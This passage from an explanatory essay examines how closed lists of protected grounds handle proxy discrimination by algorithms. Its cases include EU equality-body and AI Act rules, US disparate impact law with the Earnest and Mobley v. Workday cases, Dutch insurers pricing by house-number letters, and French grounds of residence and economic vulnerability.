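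A summary by ENIL, a European disability network, shows that the new powers largely follow the closed list of grounds. An equality body therefore need not have any power to investigate a phone operator that turns away poor customers. In its *Legal Digest Understanding the New EU Directives on Standards for Equality Bodies* (2024), Equinet, the equality bodies' own network, urges governments to go beyond these minimum requirements.

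Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put both directives into national law. The European Commission's *JUL2026-NON-COM CYCLE* (2026) lists a case against Estonia for not reporting its measures under the first directive. In June the European Commission (2026) adopted indicators for comparing how well equality bodies function, but governments do not have to report on them until 2031.

### What the AI Act adds

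Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation, which covers some decisions that the GDPR's right does not. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, even if a human makes the final choice. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring, and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance. Like CK's, the explanation is about one person's case, so it has the same weakness.

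The rules on documentation could be more useful for finding proxies. Providers of high-risk systems must document their testing, including the metrics they used for potentially discriminatory impacts. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including government-designated equality bodies, can obtain this documentation when they need it for their work. If it isn't enough to show whether the system discriminates, they can ask for a technical test. A regulator could therefore get figures on whole groups without waiting for a victim to sue, if the company has data on those groups.

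A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in areas such as credit and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 77 and 86 depend on the high-risk category, so they are unlikely to help much before those dates.

Kgomosotho considers the AI Act mainly a product safety law and finds that it doesn't address proxies enough. The Act can support non-discrimination law but doesn't replace it, and the Dutch institute decided the Facebook case under equality law. The Act probably doesn't cover a simple table of points like DUO's, so an equality body would need its own powers to investigate one.

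## Lending and hiring in the United States

Federal discrimination statutes in the United States also have closed lists of protected grounds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main employment statute, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and separate statutes cover age and disability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers lending, has a somewhat longer list that includes marital status and income from public assistance. Since April 2025 the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact claims, which are based on a practice's effects, but it has not changed the lists. This makes it easier to see how much a closed list protects against proxies without such claims.

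### From Griggs to the four-fifths rule

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, used to restrict Black workers at one plant to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, the company began requiring new hires in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having the high-school diploma it already required. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the diploma requirement were doing the same jobs well without one.

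The timing suggests masking, but the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the workers didn't need to prove intent, because Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show a business necessity. Duke Power could not show that either the diploma or the tests were related to job performance. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991.

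A worker who brings a disparate impact claim has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity on a listed ground. If the parts of a decision process can't be separated, she can challenge the whole process, which could help when a model combines hundreds of inputs. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer proves this, the worker wins if she identifies a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt. In the United States the worker has to find that alternative, whereas the European test of indirect discrimination treats alternatives as part of the defendant's justification.

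In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for deciding when a disparity is large enough to matter. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of disparate impact. In this invented example, an employer uses a written test but could have asked applicants to do a sample of the work:

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Ratio of pass rates |
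|---|---|---|---|
| Number of applicants | 200 | 100 | |
| Pass the written test | 120 (60%) | 42 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Pass the work sample | 110 (55%) | 48 (48%) | 0.87 |

The written test fails the four-fifths rule and the work sample passes it. If the work sample predicts performance just as well and costs about the same, it is a less discriminatory alternative.

The rule is crude, and when few people apply, one person's result can change the outcome. If 12 of 20 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants passed the written test, the ratio would be 0.67, but one more Black applicant passing would raise it to 0.83. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the difference. The rule can miss large disparities in failure rates when almost everyone passes. With pass rates of 98% and 94%, the ratio is 0.96, although the second group is three times as likely to fail.

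### The default rate at an applicant's college

The student lender Earnest used a criterion much like Duke Power's diploma requirement. Until September 2017, its scoring model for student loan refinancing included the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often a college's former students default. Applicants whose college had a high default rate could get a lower score, which could lead to a higher interest rate or a refusal. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement that ended the state's investigation, that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

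A college's default rate contains no information about any individual's race, but American colleges differ in their racial make-up, and students from poorer families probably default more often. Earnest could argue that the rate helps to predict defaults. But borrowers who refinance student loans have usually started to repay them, so the lender could look at each applicant's own repayment record, which might be a less discriminatory alternative.

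Earnest's staff had picked the model's inputs and weights by hand. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the first model's decisions. If some of those decisions dated from before September 2017, the later model could have reproduced some of the effect of the default rate without using it.

Until June 2023, the lender also refused anyone who did not have at least a green card, the American permit for permanent residents. ECOA does not list immigration status, so the attorney general argued that the rule risked a disparate outcome by national origin, which ECOA does list. In Europe, Ismar Huskic failed to establish a similar connection between an unlisted trait and a listed ground after a Danish lender asked him for extra documents because of his birthplace.

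The case was based on ECOA, including the effects test that federal rules then recognised, and on Chapter 93A, a Massachusetts statute that forbids unfair and deceptive practices in any trade. Chapter 93A has no list of protected grounds, and under it the attorney general treated Earnest's failure to test its models for disparate impact as an unfair practice in itself. A general ban of this kind could in principle protect groups that no list mentions. But all the applicants whom the attorney general described as harmed were Black, Hispanic or not American citizens, so the case doesn't show that a poor white graduate of the same college would have had a claim.

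American lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. Earnest's employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational inputs such as the default rate, so employees picked another reason when the real one was missing. An applicant could therefore have lost points because of her college and received a letter giving a different reason. An official with the power to demand the lender's records found the proxy, which applicants' right to an explanation had not revealed.

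Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). It also agreed not to use the default rate or the college's rank in any model and to stop automatically refusing people without a green card. It must test its models for discrimination every year, keep the inputs and outcome of each application, and report to the attorney general for several years. Earnest denied the allegations. Because it settled, no court decided whether using the default rate was justified. The settlement does not give the size of the disparity.

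### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday software to handle applications, and all of them rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday in 2023. His résumé mentions Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race to the software, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). They also allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias, but Workday disputes this.

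The lawsuit now has several plaintiffs, who allege discrimination against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. These grounds are all on the federal lists, so the closed lists have not obstructed the case. Judge Rita Lin dismissed an Asian American applicant's claim, but only because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

Proving discrimination has been harder. In January 2024 Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit because one man's rejections could not show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). Mobley then filed a more detailed complaint. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed but rejected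 the claim that Workday intended employers to discriminate.

She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants. At the hearing, she had asked Workday's lawyer about an imaginary software company whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the software company could not be liable either, nobody would be liable for a proxy that was chosen on purpose.

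Two 2026 rulings against Workday are less secure than they may look. In March, Lin rejected the company's argument that the age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants sue over discriminatory effects. But two federal appeals courts have sided with Workday on this point, HR Dive notes, so a higher court could overturn her ruling. In June, she refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software can use "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The law firm Duane Morris points out that Workday had argued only that the plaintiff lacked permission to add this theory. Lin therefore did not have to decide whether the theory was legally sufficient.

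### The evidence that applicants can get

Workday says that its software considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the test data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, writing for Duane Morris, report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge denied the request in May 2026. The data were confidential because Workday's lawyers had curated them and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias without showing the plaintiffs the results. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their testing so that their data stay confidential too.

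The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday has no right to obtain those data on demand. The plaintiffs have sent demands directly to employers, some of which told them to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it files with the government, since it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. But the standard annual report counts employees by race, sex and type of job, and doesn't include their ages or identify rejected applicants.

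The missing data matter most for the age claim. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to sue together, which required Mobley to meet only a low bar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

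- There is no evidence that the challenged features scored most of these people at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it.
- The applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The missing age data may defeat the claim, but they don't show that the software treats older applicants fairly. The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds, because people joined the lawsuit after employers had rejected or ignored them. Their experiences would look alike whether or not the software made things worse. Most applications fail anyway. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every thirteen applications. A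 useful study would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants, both at employers with the feature and at employers without it. That requires the data the plaintiffs have not been able to get.

Lin will hear Workday's request on 9 March 2027, together with the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of much larger groups. Workday says those groups would include millions of applicants.

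### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order can direct agencies but can't change a statute.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment statutes, supported Mobley in court in 2024. In September 2025 it told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, according to an internal memo reported by the Associated Press. Workers whose complaints it closes can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII, but they have to pay for the investigation themselves.

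The change in lending went further because it altered the rules as well as their enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements ECOA. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) reports that the regulation had recognised the effects test for decades, but in April 2026 the CFPB deleted the references to it and added a sentence saying that ECOA does not provide for the test. The new rule took effect on 21 July. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

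The bureau makes a serious legal argument that ECOA lacks the wording about effects found in some other discrimination statutes, as WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* explains. Defenders of the old rule can reply that the regulation used to cite the statute's history as evidence that Congress wanted the *Griggs* test to apply to lending.

Two advocacy groups and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination sued the bureau in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau. Even if the challengers win, ECOA protects lenders that relied on an official rule in good faith before a court struck it down, so some borrowers may never get compensation.

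In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its disparate impact rule. Deleting the rule cannot undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The Act also covers mortgages, so whether a borrower can bring such a claim now depends on what the loan is for.

| Area | Position of the federal agency | Can a private plaintiff sue over effects? |
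|---|---|---|
| Employment (race, sex, religion) | Closes complaints based only on effects | Yes, under Title VII |
| Job applicants over 40 | Closes complaints based only on effects | Courts disagree |
| Housing and mortgages | Proposed deleting its rule | Yes, under the 2015 decision |
| Other loans | Says that ECOA does not allow it | Not under the current regulation, which is before a court |

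State law can fill part of the gap. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Illinois restricts employers' use of zip codes. If Massachusetts brought the Earnest case today, its argument about race and the default rate would be hard to sustain under ECOA, but it could still call the practice unfair under Chapter 93A.

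### Quotas and the limits of intent

Critics say that disparate impact pushes firms towards quotas. An employer can't be sure that a court will accept its test as necessary, but it can reduce the risk of a lawsuit by hiring from each group in proportion. Fear of a lawsuit led the city of New Haven to throw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination against the mostly white firefighters who had done well, because the city did not have strong enough evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

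The law also limits the pressure to use quotas. Title VII does not require employers to correct an imbalance by giving one group preference, and it has banned adjusting test scores by race since 1991. Companies that use algorithms often have a better option than a quota. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that several models will usually be about equally accurate but produce different disparities. A company can pick the model with the smallest disparity before anyone applies. A critic could still object that the company chose the model for its racial effects, but the company has not reserved a job for anyone.

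Defenders of disparate impact answer that without it, a proxy is unlawful only if someone can prove intent. Claims under the US Constitution already work this way. In the 1970s, Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for many government jobs, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. A woman who had repeatedly lost out to veterans sued. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), accepting that the state had acted "in spite of" the effect on women, not "because of" it. Without disparate impact, a company that unintentionally used an accurate proxy would have the same defense.

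Intentional discrimination is also hard to prove. The CFPB now looks for direct evidence of it, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), but a lender that deliberately uses a proxy to hide discrimination is unlikely to leave much.

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), by Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, explains why AI widens this gap. Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral criterion that is valuable to a company at least partly because it correlates with a protected ground. People used to do this mostly on purpose, but a model can do it without anyone's knowledge whenever the protected ground helps to predict the outcome and the company has left that ground out of the data.

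In one of their examples, the law forbids an insurer to use genetic information, such as whether a customer carries a variant that raises the risk of cancer. The insurer's model might instead set higher prices for members of an online group that campaigns for testing for the variant. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variant. A ban on intentional discrimination doesn't cover this, because the insurer only wanted accurate prices.

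Prince and Schwarcz doubt that disparate impact law is enough. A company can easily defend a proxy that predicts well as a business necessity, and an alternative that carries less information about the protected ground may predict less well. They want companies to disclose more data about the effects of their models, and they discuss statistical corrections like the one actuaries have developed for insurance prices.

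An open list would make more difference to a law that requires intent than to one that covers effects. Earnest knowingly gave lower scores to people from certain colleges. Under ECOA's closed list and the current regulation, that is lawful unless someone can prove that the reason was a listed ground such as race. Under an open rule, the college could itself be the ground, so Earnest would have to justify the distinction even if nobody knew the applicants' race. A longer closed list would do this only if the legislature had thought to include the college a person attended.

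## House numbers in Dutch car insurance

In August 2015, the Dutch consumers' association, Consumentenbond, reported that a man at number 83A in a street in The Hague paid €105 more for car insurance than his neighbour at number 83 for the same cover. Nobody has shown that a letter after a house number disadvantages a group on the Dutch list of protected grounds, whereas an American attorney general could connect a college's default rate with race. The surcharge is therefore a good example of what a closed list leaves out.

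The association compared 31 insurers in the province of Utrecht and found that 17 used postcodes to set premiums, according to DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015). Seven of the 17 also used the letters at the end of the postcode, which narrow the area to a few dozen residents. Three (SNS Reaal, BLG Wonen and Vivat) even used the letter after the house number.

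The association found that in 2022 some drivers still paid up to €200 a year more than a next-door neighbour with the same age, sex and car. Van Bekkum (2026) reports this finding in *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Zuiderveen Borgesius co-supervised. It is unclear whether any insurer still uses the letter itself.

### What the letter might indicate

SNS Reaal would not explain its prices, because competitors might learn from them. Another insurer, ASR, said that premiums differ within a street if it has different kinds of housing. This makes some sense, because a letter after a house number often marks a flat or part of a divided house. In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, an interview about the thesis, van Bekkum says that insurers point to correlations with things like income or neighbourhood crime.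 For example, an algorithm might treat a very high house number as a sign of a block of flats where criminals are more likely to live.

Parking could also partly explain the price difference, since people in flats are less likely to have a garage, but an insurer can ask customers where they park. The insurers published no claims data, so outsiders can't tell whether drivers at lettered addresses cost insurers €105 more.

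### Why the resident of 83A has no claim

The Dutch Equal Treatment Act covers religion, belief, political opinion, race, sex, nationality, sexual orientation and marital status, and separate acts cover age and disability. The resident of 83A could rely on these laws only by showing that the surcharge particularly disadvantages a group protected on one of these grounds. Suppose that 20% of drivers with a migration background live at lettered addresses, compared with 10% of other drivers. An insurer that charges €105 for the letter would collect an average of €21 per driver from the first group and €10.50 from the second. That difference might be enough to start a claim of indirect discrimination, and the insurer would have to justify its price. No one seems to have published such figures, although the national statistics office could probably produce them.

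The type of home someone lives in can be a proxy for ethnicity. In 2018, the equality body decided that a Dutch insurer had directly discriminated by refusing home insurance to people living in caravans, because the exclusion affected Roma. Van Bekkum notes that the insurer may not have expected this. Living in a caravan and having a letter in one's address are both neutral facts about housing, but only living in a caravan had a known connection to an ethnic group.

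Without such a connection, equal treatment law doesn't require the insurer to justify the surcharge, or even to show that the letter predicts claims. As in the second version of the electricity deposit, better access to the insurer's data would help only if it revealed a disadvantaged group.

### The complaints that remain

One complaint about such prices is that the poor pay more. Nobody has measured this for house letters, but the Dazure case, about postcode-based life insurance premiums, shows how large the effect can be. *Advies aan Dazure B.V. over premiedifferentiatie op basis van postcode* (2014), an opinion from the Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, reports that a 40-year-old non-smoker buying €100,000 of cover for 25 years paid €19.40 a month in the poorest postcodes and €13.58 in the richest. That is 43% more, or about €1,750 over the term.

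Dazure had a good statistical reason. Men aged 40 in the lowest income group could expect to live another 36.2 years, compared with 43.4 in the highest. The company said it passed on only part of the difference in risk. But it used the average income of the postcode, so a poor customer in a rich area got a discount and a rich customer in a poor area paid extra.

Another complaint is that the criterion seems irrelevant. Sometimes the insurer knows why the criterion matters but the customer doesn't. Van Bekkum imagines a car colour that matches the houses in certain cities, which makes the car harder to see in some light. A customer would be baffled to see the price rise after entering the colour, but the insurer could explain why. In other cases, the insurer has only a correlation that a model found and can offer no further explanation.

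The third complaint, which Alice also had about her electricity deposit, is that the prediction is wrong for many individuals. This complaint is weaker for insurance. Suppose that 6% of drivers at lettered addresses make a claim each year, compared with 4% of others, and that the average claim is €5,250. The extra two claims per hundred drivers cost €105 per driver. Of every hundred drivers who pay the surcharge, 94 make no claim that year, but they didn't necessarily pay too much, because they were insured against the risk of a claim. A careful driver has a better complaint if the insurer could have measured her own driving but used her address instead.

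### A survey of 999 people

In *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) surveyed 999 Dutch adults online about the fairness of different ways to set an insurance premium. Respondents read one-sentence descriptions of these methods and rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that each was fair, acceptable and logical, and that the customer could influence the premium. The table shows whether the average answer was above the neutral midpoint of 3.

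| Basis for the premium | Fair? | Logical? | Can the customer influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving style, measured by a device in the car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum speed of the car | Yes | No | No |
| Price of the car | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age | No | Neutral | No |
| Postcode | No | No | No |
| Letter after the house number | No | No | No |
| Odd or even house number | No | No | No |
| Discount for walking 10,000 steps a day (life insurance) | No | No | No |

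Respondents found house numbers the least logical basis. They rated odd or even numbers, which the researchers included as another test, slightly worse than letters. They also rejected insurance offered only to certain groups, whether family doctors or the unemployed.

They disliked practices that make poor people pay more, even by accident. One question described an insurer that charges more for burglary insurance in neighbourhoods with more burglaries, and added that poorer people therefore pay more on average. Its average fairness score was 1.78. Another described life insurance that costs more for poorer people, and added that people with a migration background therefore pay more on average. That scored 1.99. The law treats the two descriptions very differently, since only the second mentions a group with a protected ground, but respondents found both clearly unfair. (The scores don't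 show which harm they considered worse, because the two questions were about different products.)

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues conclude that people find a practice fairer if they think it is logical or that they can influence the premium. In their statistical model, perceived logic accounted for 84% of the variation in fairness scores and perceived influence for 54%. These figures probably overstate how closely the judgments are related. The model seems to use one average per respondent, so its results partly reflect some people's general tendency to agree with survey statements. "I find it logical" and "I think this is fair" may also express much the same approval. Two practices don't fit the pattern, since respondents found using the car's price logical but unfair and using its maximum speed illogical but fair. This is odd enough to raise the possibility that a label was swapped.

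The survey has other limits. Its respondents came from a paid online panel, and people with little education made up 18% of the sample, compared with 26% of the population. Most descriptions gave no reason for the practice and no amount, and people might feel differently about a surcharge of €5 than about one of €200. They might also buy the cheapest policy regardless of how its insurer sets prices. Still, these limits are unlikely to change the result for house numbers, because hardly any practice scored well and house numbers were near the bottom.

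### Banning one characteristic at a time

Besides the three complaints above, Van Bekkum's account of unfair differentiation considers whether customers can influence the price and whether it excludes some of them from insurance altogether. On influence, Van Bekkum borrows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between "option luck" and "brute luck". Someone who loses money on a share has bad option luck, because he chose to gamble, while someone hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Living at 83A is closer to brute luck because, although the resident chose the home, hardly anyone chooses a home with car insurance in mind.

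Insurers can exclude people without refusing them. The Dutch insurer Promovendum advertises to highly educated people, who it says make fewer claims. It doesn't turn other people away, but they are less likely to apply. An insurer with a precise model could also charge the riskiest drivers more than they can afford. The Dutch insurers' association monitors this and, according to the thesis, had so far found no evidence of it.

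Van Bekkum concludes that insurers are likely to create new risks of unfairness as they adopt machine learning, and that current law offers little explicit protection against unfair differentiation. The EU's AI Act requires providers to deal with bias that leads to unlawful discrimination, but pricing by house number is not unlawful discrimination. Insurers can more easily check whether a criterion raises prices for poor people than whether it does so for an ethnic group, because data protection law specially restricts data about ethnicity but not data about income or house numbers.

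In the Radboud University interview, van Bekkum says that banning the use of a characteristic such as the house number only treats the symptoms, because an algorithm will always find other characteristics. One of these could be the postcode. There are about 440,000 Dutch postcode areas, so each has roughly 40 residents. An insurer that could no longer use the letter in 83A could still charge everyone in a block of flats more if the block had its own postcode. If it could not use postcodes either, it might use the size of the home or the length of time someone has lived there.

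But "always" is too strong, because a substitute usually contains only part of the information. In Oxera's example of the ban on pricing by sex, engine size replaced some of the effect of sex, but the average gap between men and women still halved. A ban on house letters would help the resident of 83A if the neighbours at 83 shared a postcode with them, since the insurer would then need another reason to charge them different prices. Bans of this kind are a poor general solution mainly because a legislature would have to discover each strange criterion before banning it.

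### Artificial immutability

Sandra Wachter proposed a more general solution in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022). She considers algorithm-created groups that match no protected ground, such as dog owners or users of a certain web browser. These groups have no shared history of oppression, so they don't fit well into existing law.

Wachter argues that they nevertheless deserve protection, because people can be as stuck in them as in a group defined by an immutable characteristic. Even if a characteristic is easy to change in principle, someone can't change her behaviour to escape a criterion if she doesn't know about it, can't understand it, or the model changes before she acts. Wachter thinks the law should treat this as a harm if it keeps her from important things such as a job or a loan.

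The theory only partly fits house numbers. Before 2015, the resident of 83A had no reason to suspect that the letter mattered, which is the kind of hidden obstacle Wachter describes. Publication removed that obstacle, but he still couldn't do much about his address, for the ordinary reason that moving house is expensive. Showing customers the criterion would help a browser user, who could switch browsers, much more than it would help him.

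But he could switch insurers, since 28 of the 31 in the comparison did not use the letter. It is therefore hard to say the letter kept him from anything important. He would have a stronger case if every insurer used it, because Dutch drivers must have liability insurance.

Immutability can explain why someone should be allowed to ask for a justification, but a court must still decide whether the justification is good enough. Nearly everyone belongs to dozens of groups that they can't easily leave, such as people who passed their driving test last year, and insurers have good reason to charge new drivers more. A legislature also couldn't name all the groups in advance on a closed list, because a model can create new ones every time a company retrains it.

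### The case for leaving prices alone

Insurers can reply that their business is to sort people by risk. In answer to questions from the lower house, the Dutch government said that insurers are free to limit their products to certain groups and vary their premiums, as long as they obey discrimination law, and that this can benefit customers (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The insurers' association told the television programme EenVandaag that it is good if one insurer focuses on young people and another on business drivers, because customers can easily compare quotes online.

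Charging everyone the same price would also make some drivers pay more. If a tenth of drivers live at lettered addresses and really cost €105 more to insure, a single price would save each of them €94.50 and add €10.50 to everyone else's premium, including that of some poor drivers. A competitor that kept using the letter could attract the drivers who cost less to insure, as with the corrected prices for men and women, so a single insurer might struggle to give it up. But 28 insurers apparently managed without the letter, so this pressure can't have been very strong.

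Common statistical tests of fairness are little help here. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises work by Baumann and Loi, who argue that two of them, independence and separation, are unsuitable for insurance premiums. Independence requires premiums to have the same distribution in every group, even if one group makes far more claims. Separation requires this only among people with the same actual outcome. If premiums reflect new drivers' higher accident rate, for instance, new drivers who had no accident will still have paid more than experienced drivers who had none. A price that matched everyone's risk perfectly would therefore fail both tests.

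A price can seem unfair without being discriminatory. Respondents disliked almost every way of setting a premium in the survey, so an insurer that had to avoid unpopular criteria would have few left. Van Bekkum accepts this and notes that the survey was not a referendum. Van Bekkum also points out that companies have freedom of contract and that insurers are adopting AI slowly enough for lawmakers to wait. However, a technology company could enter the market and force insurers to move faster. If lawmakers do act, Van Bekkum thinks rules written for insurance are more promising than general ones.

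These are good arguments against banning prices that people dislike, but they assume that the prices match risk, which is not always true. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, reported in *Een eerlijke premie voor loyale verzekerden* (2025) that almost half of the non-life insurers it studied made higher profits on loyal customers in at least one type of insurance. An insurer that had to show that a house letter predicts claims could still price risk.

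### Poverty as a missing ground

Critics of closed lists complain less often about strange criteria such as house numbers than about the omission of socio-economic status, which includes income, education and occupation. The European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both mention social origin, but the Dutch Equal Treatment Act does not. According to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Wetgevingsadvies mogelijkheid tot opname van de grond 'opleidingsniveau'* (2024), international monitoring bodies have repeatedly asked the Dutch government why. In April 2022 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called on all member states to add both social origin and socio-economic status to their equality laws.

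The case for adding it is that this kind of disadvantage is widespread and algorithms can easily detect signs of it. Existing grounds give poor people some indirect protection, because poverty overlaps with ethnicity. In 2006 the Dutch equality body found that mortgage lenders were rejecting applicants from certain postcodes regardless of their own finances, and decided that this was indirect discrimination by origin. If the lenders had stopped, a poor applicant with Dutch parents would also have benefited.

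However, this protection has large gaps. If 150 of 1,000 people belong to an ethnic minority, and 30% of the minority and 10% of the majority are poor, there are 45 poor people from the minority and 85 from the majority. Minority members are three times as likely to be poor, yet about two-thirds of the poor people are from the majority. Poor people from the majority get help only where a practice also disadvantages the minority, and even then the company may have a justification, as Dazure did.

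Adding wealth or income as a protected ground would be difficult. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, warns that if the law protected wealth, rich people could claim that progressive taxes discriminate against them. This is a bigger problem for a general equality clause than for the Dutch Act, which covers work, goods and services but not most government decisions. The Act's closed list of exceptions for direct discrimination is a more serious problem. If the Act protected income, a bank could not refuse a large loan to someone who earned too little to repay it unless parliament had written an exception.

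The College voor de Rechten van de Mens considers socio-economic status too vague to add to the list of protected grounds without more research. It was more positive about education, the narrower ground on which the government had asked for advice after complaints about the treatment of vocational students. It recommended protection for customers but not for job applicants, preferably in a separate law with a general justification, like the one for age. Promovendum could then defend its focus on highly educated customers, but it would have to produce its claims statistics to do so.

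The flexible clauses in the Dutch Constitution and the human rights treaties already leave room for such grounds, but they are aimed mainly at the state. The Equal Treatment Act gives a customer more practical help, including a free complaint procedure and a shift in the burden of proof. Flexible wording also doesn't guarantee a different result. In its opinion on Dazure, the equality body concluded that the human rights treaties did not forbid pricing life insurance by income.

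## Longer lists and open lists in France, Illinois, Belgium and Finland

A legislature that wants to protect people from being sorted by postcode or income can add those characteristics to the closed list, or make the list semi-closed so that courts can add grounds. France took the first approach, and Illinois tried a narrower version by naming one proxy. Finland has an open-ended list, and Belgium has had both open and closed lists.

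### Address and poverty in French law

In 2009 the mayor of La Courneuve, a poor suburb of Paris, complained to the French equality body that the town's residents suffered discrimination because of where they lived. Parliament added place of residence to the list of protected grounds in February 2014. In June 2016 it added particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation.

A French employer who rejects applications from a certain suburb therefore discriminates directly, whatever the suburb's ethnic make-up. If the resident of number 83A lived in France, he could argue that his insurer charges him more because of his address. Dazure's customers could have made the same argument there about their postcodes.

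The new grounds came with exceptions. A company may refuse to serve an address where its staff would be in obvious danger, and measures that help residents of disadvantaged areas don't count as discrimination. For goods and services, French civil law also allows differences in treatment based on most grounds, though not ethnic origin, if they pursue a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. French car insurers can therefore still charge more in areas with more claims, and a bank can refuse a loan to someone too poor to repay it. This addresses the worry that protecting income would force banks to make bad loans. The new grounds therefore mostly give people a right to ask for a good reason when they are treated differently.

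Economic vulnerability counts only if it is apparent or known to whoever treats the person badly. This condition fits a dentist who turns away patients on state-funded health cover. It fits much less well when a company's model picks out poor customers by their phones and shopping habits, because the company's staff may not know that those customers are poor.

A challenge to the French family-benefits fund shows how the new grounds can be used. The fund scores recipients by how likely their files are to contain an overpayment, and uses the scores to choose whom to investigate. In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the practice. They had obtained older versions of the code through freedom-of-information requests, and they say that a low income, unemployment and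 an address in a poor neighbourhood raised the score.

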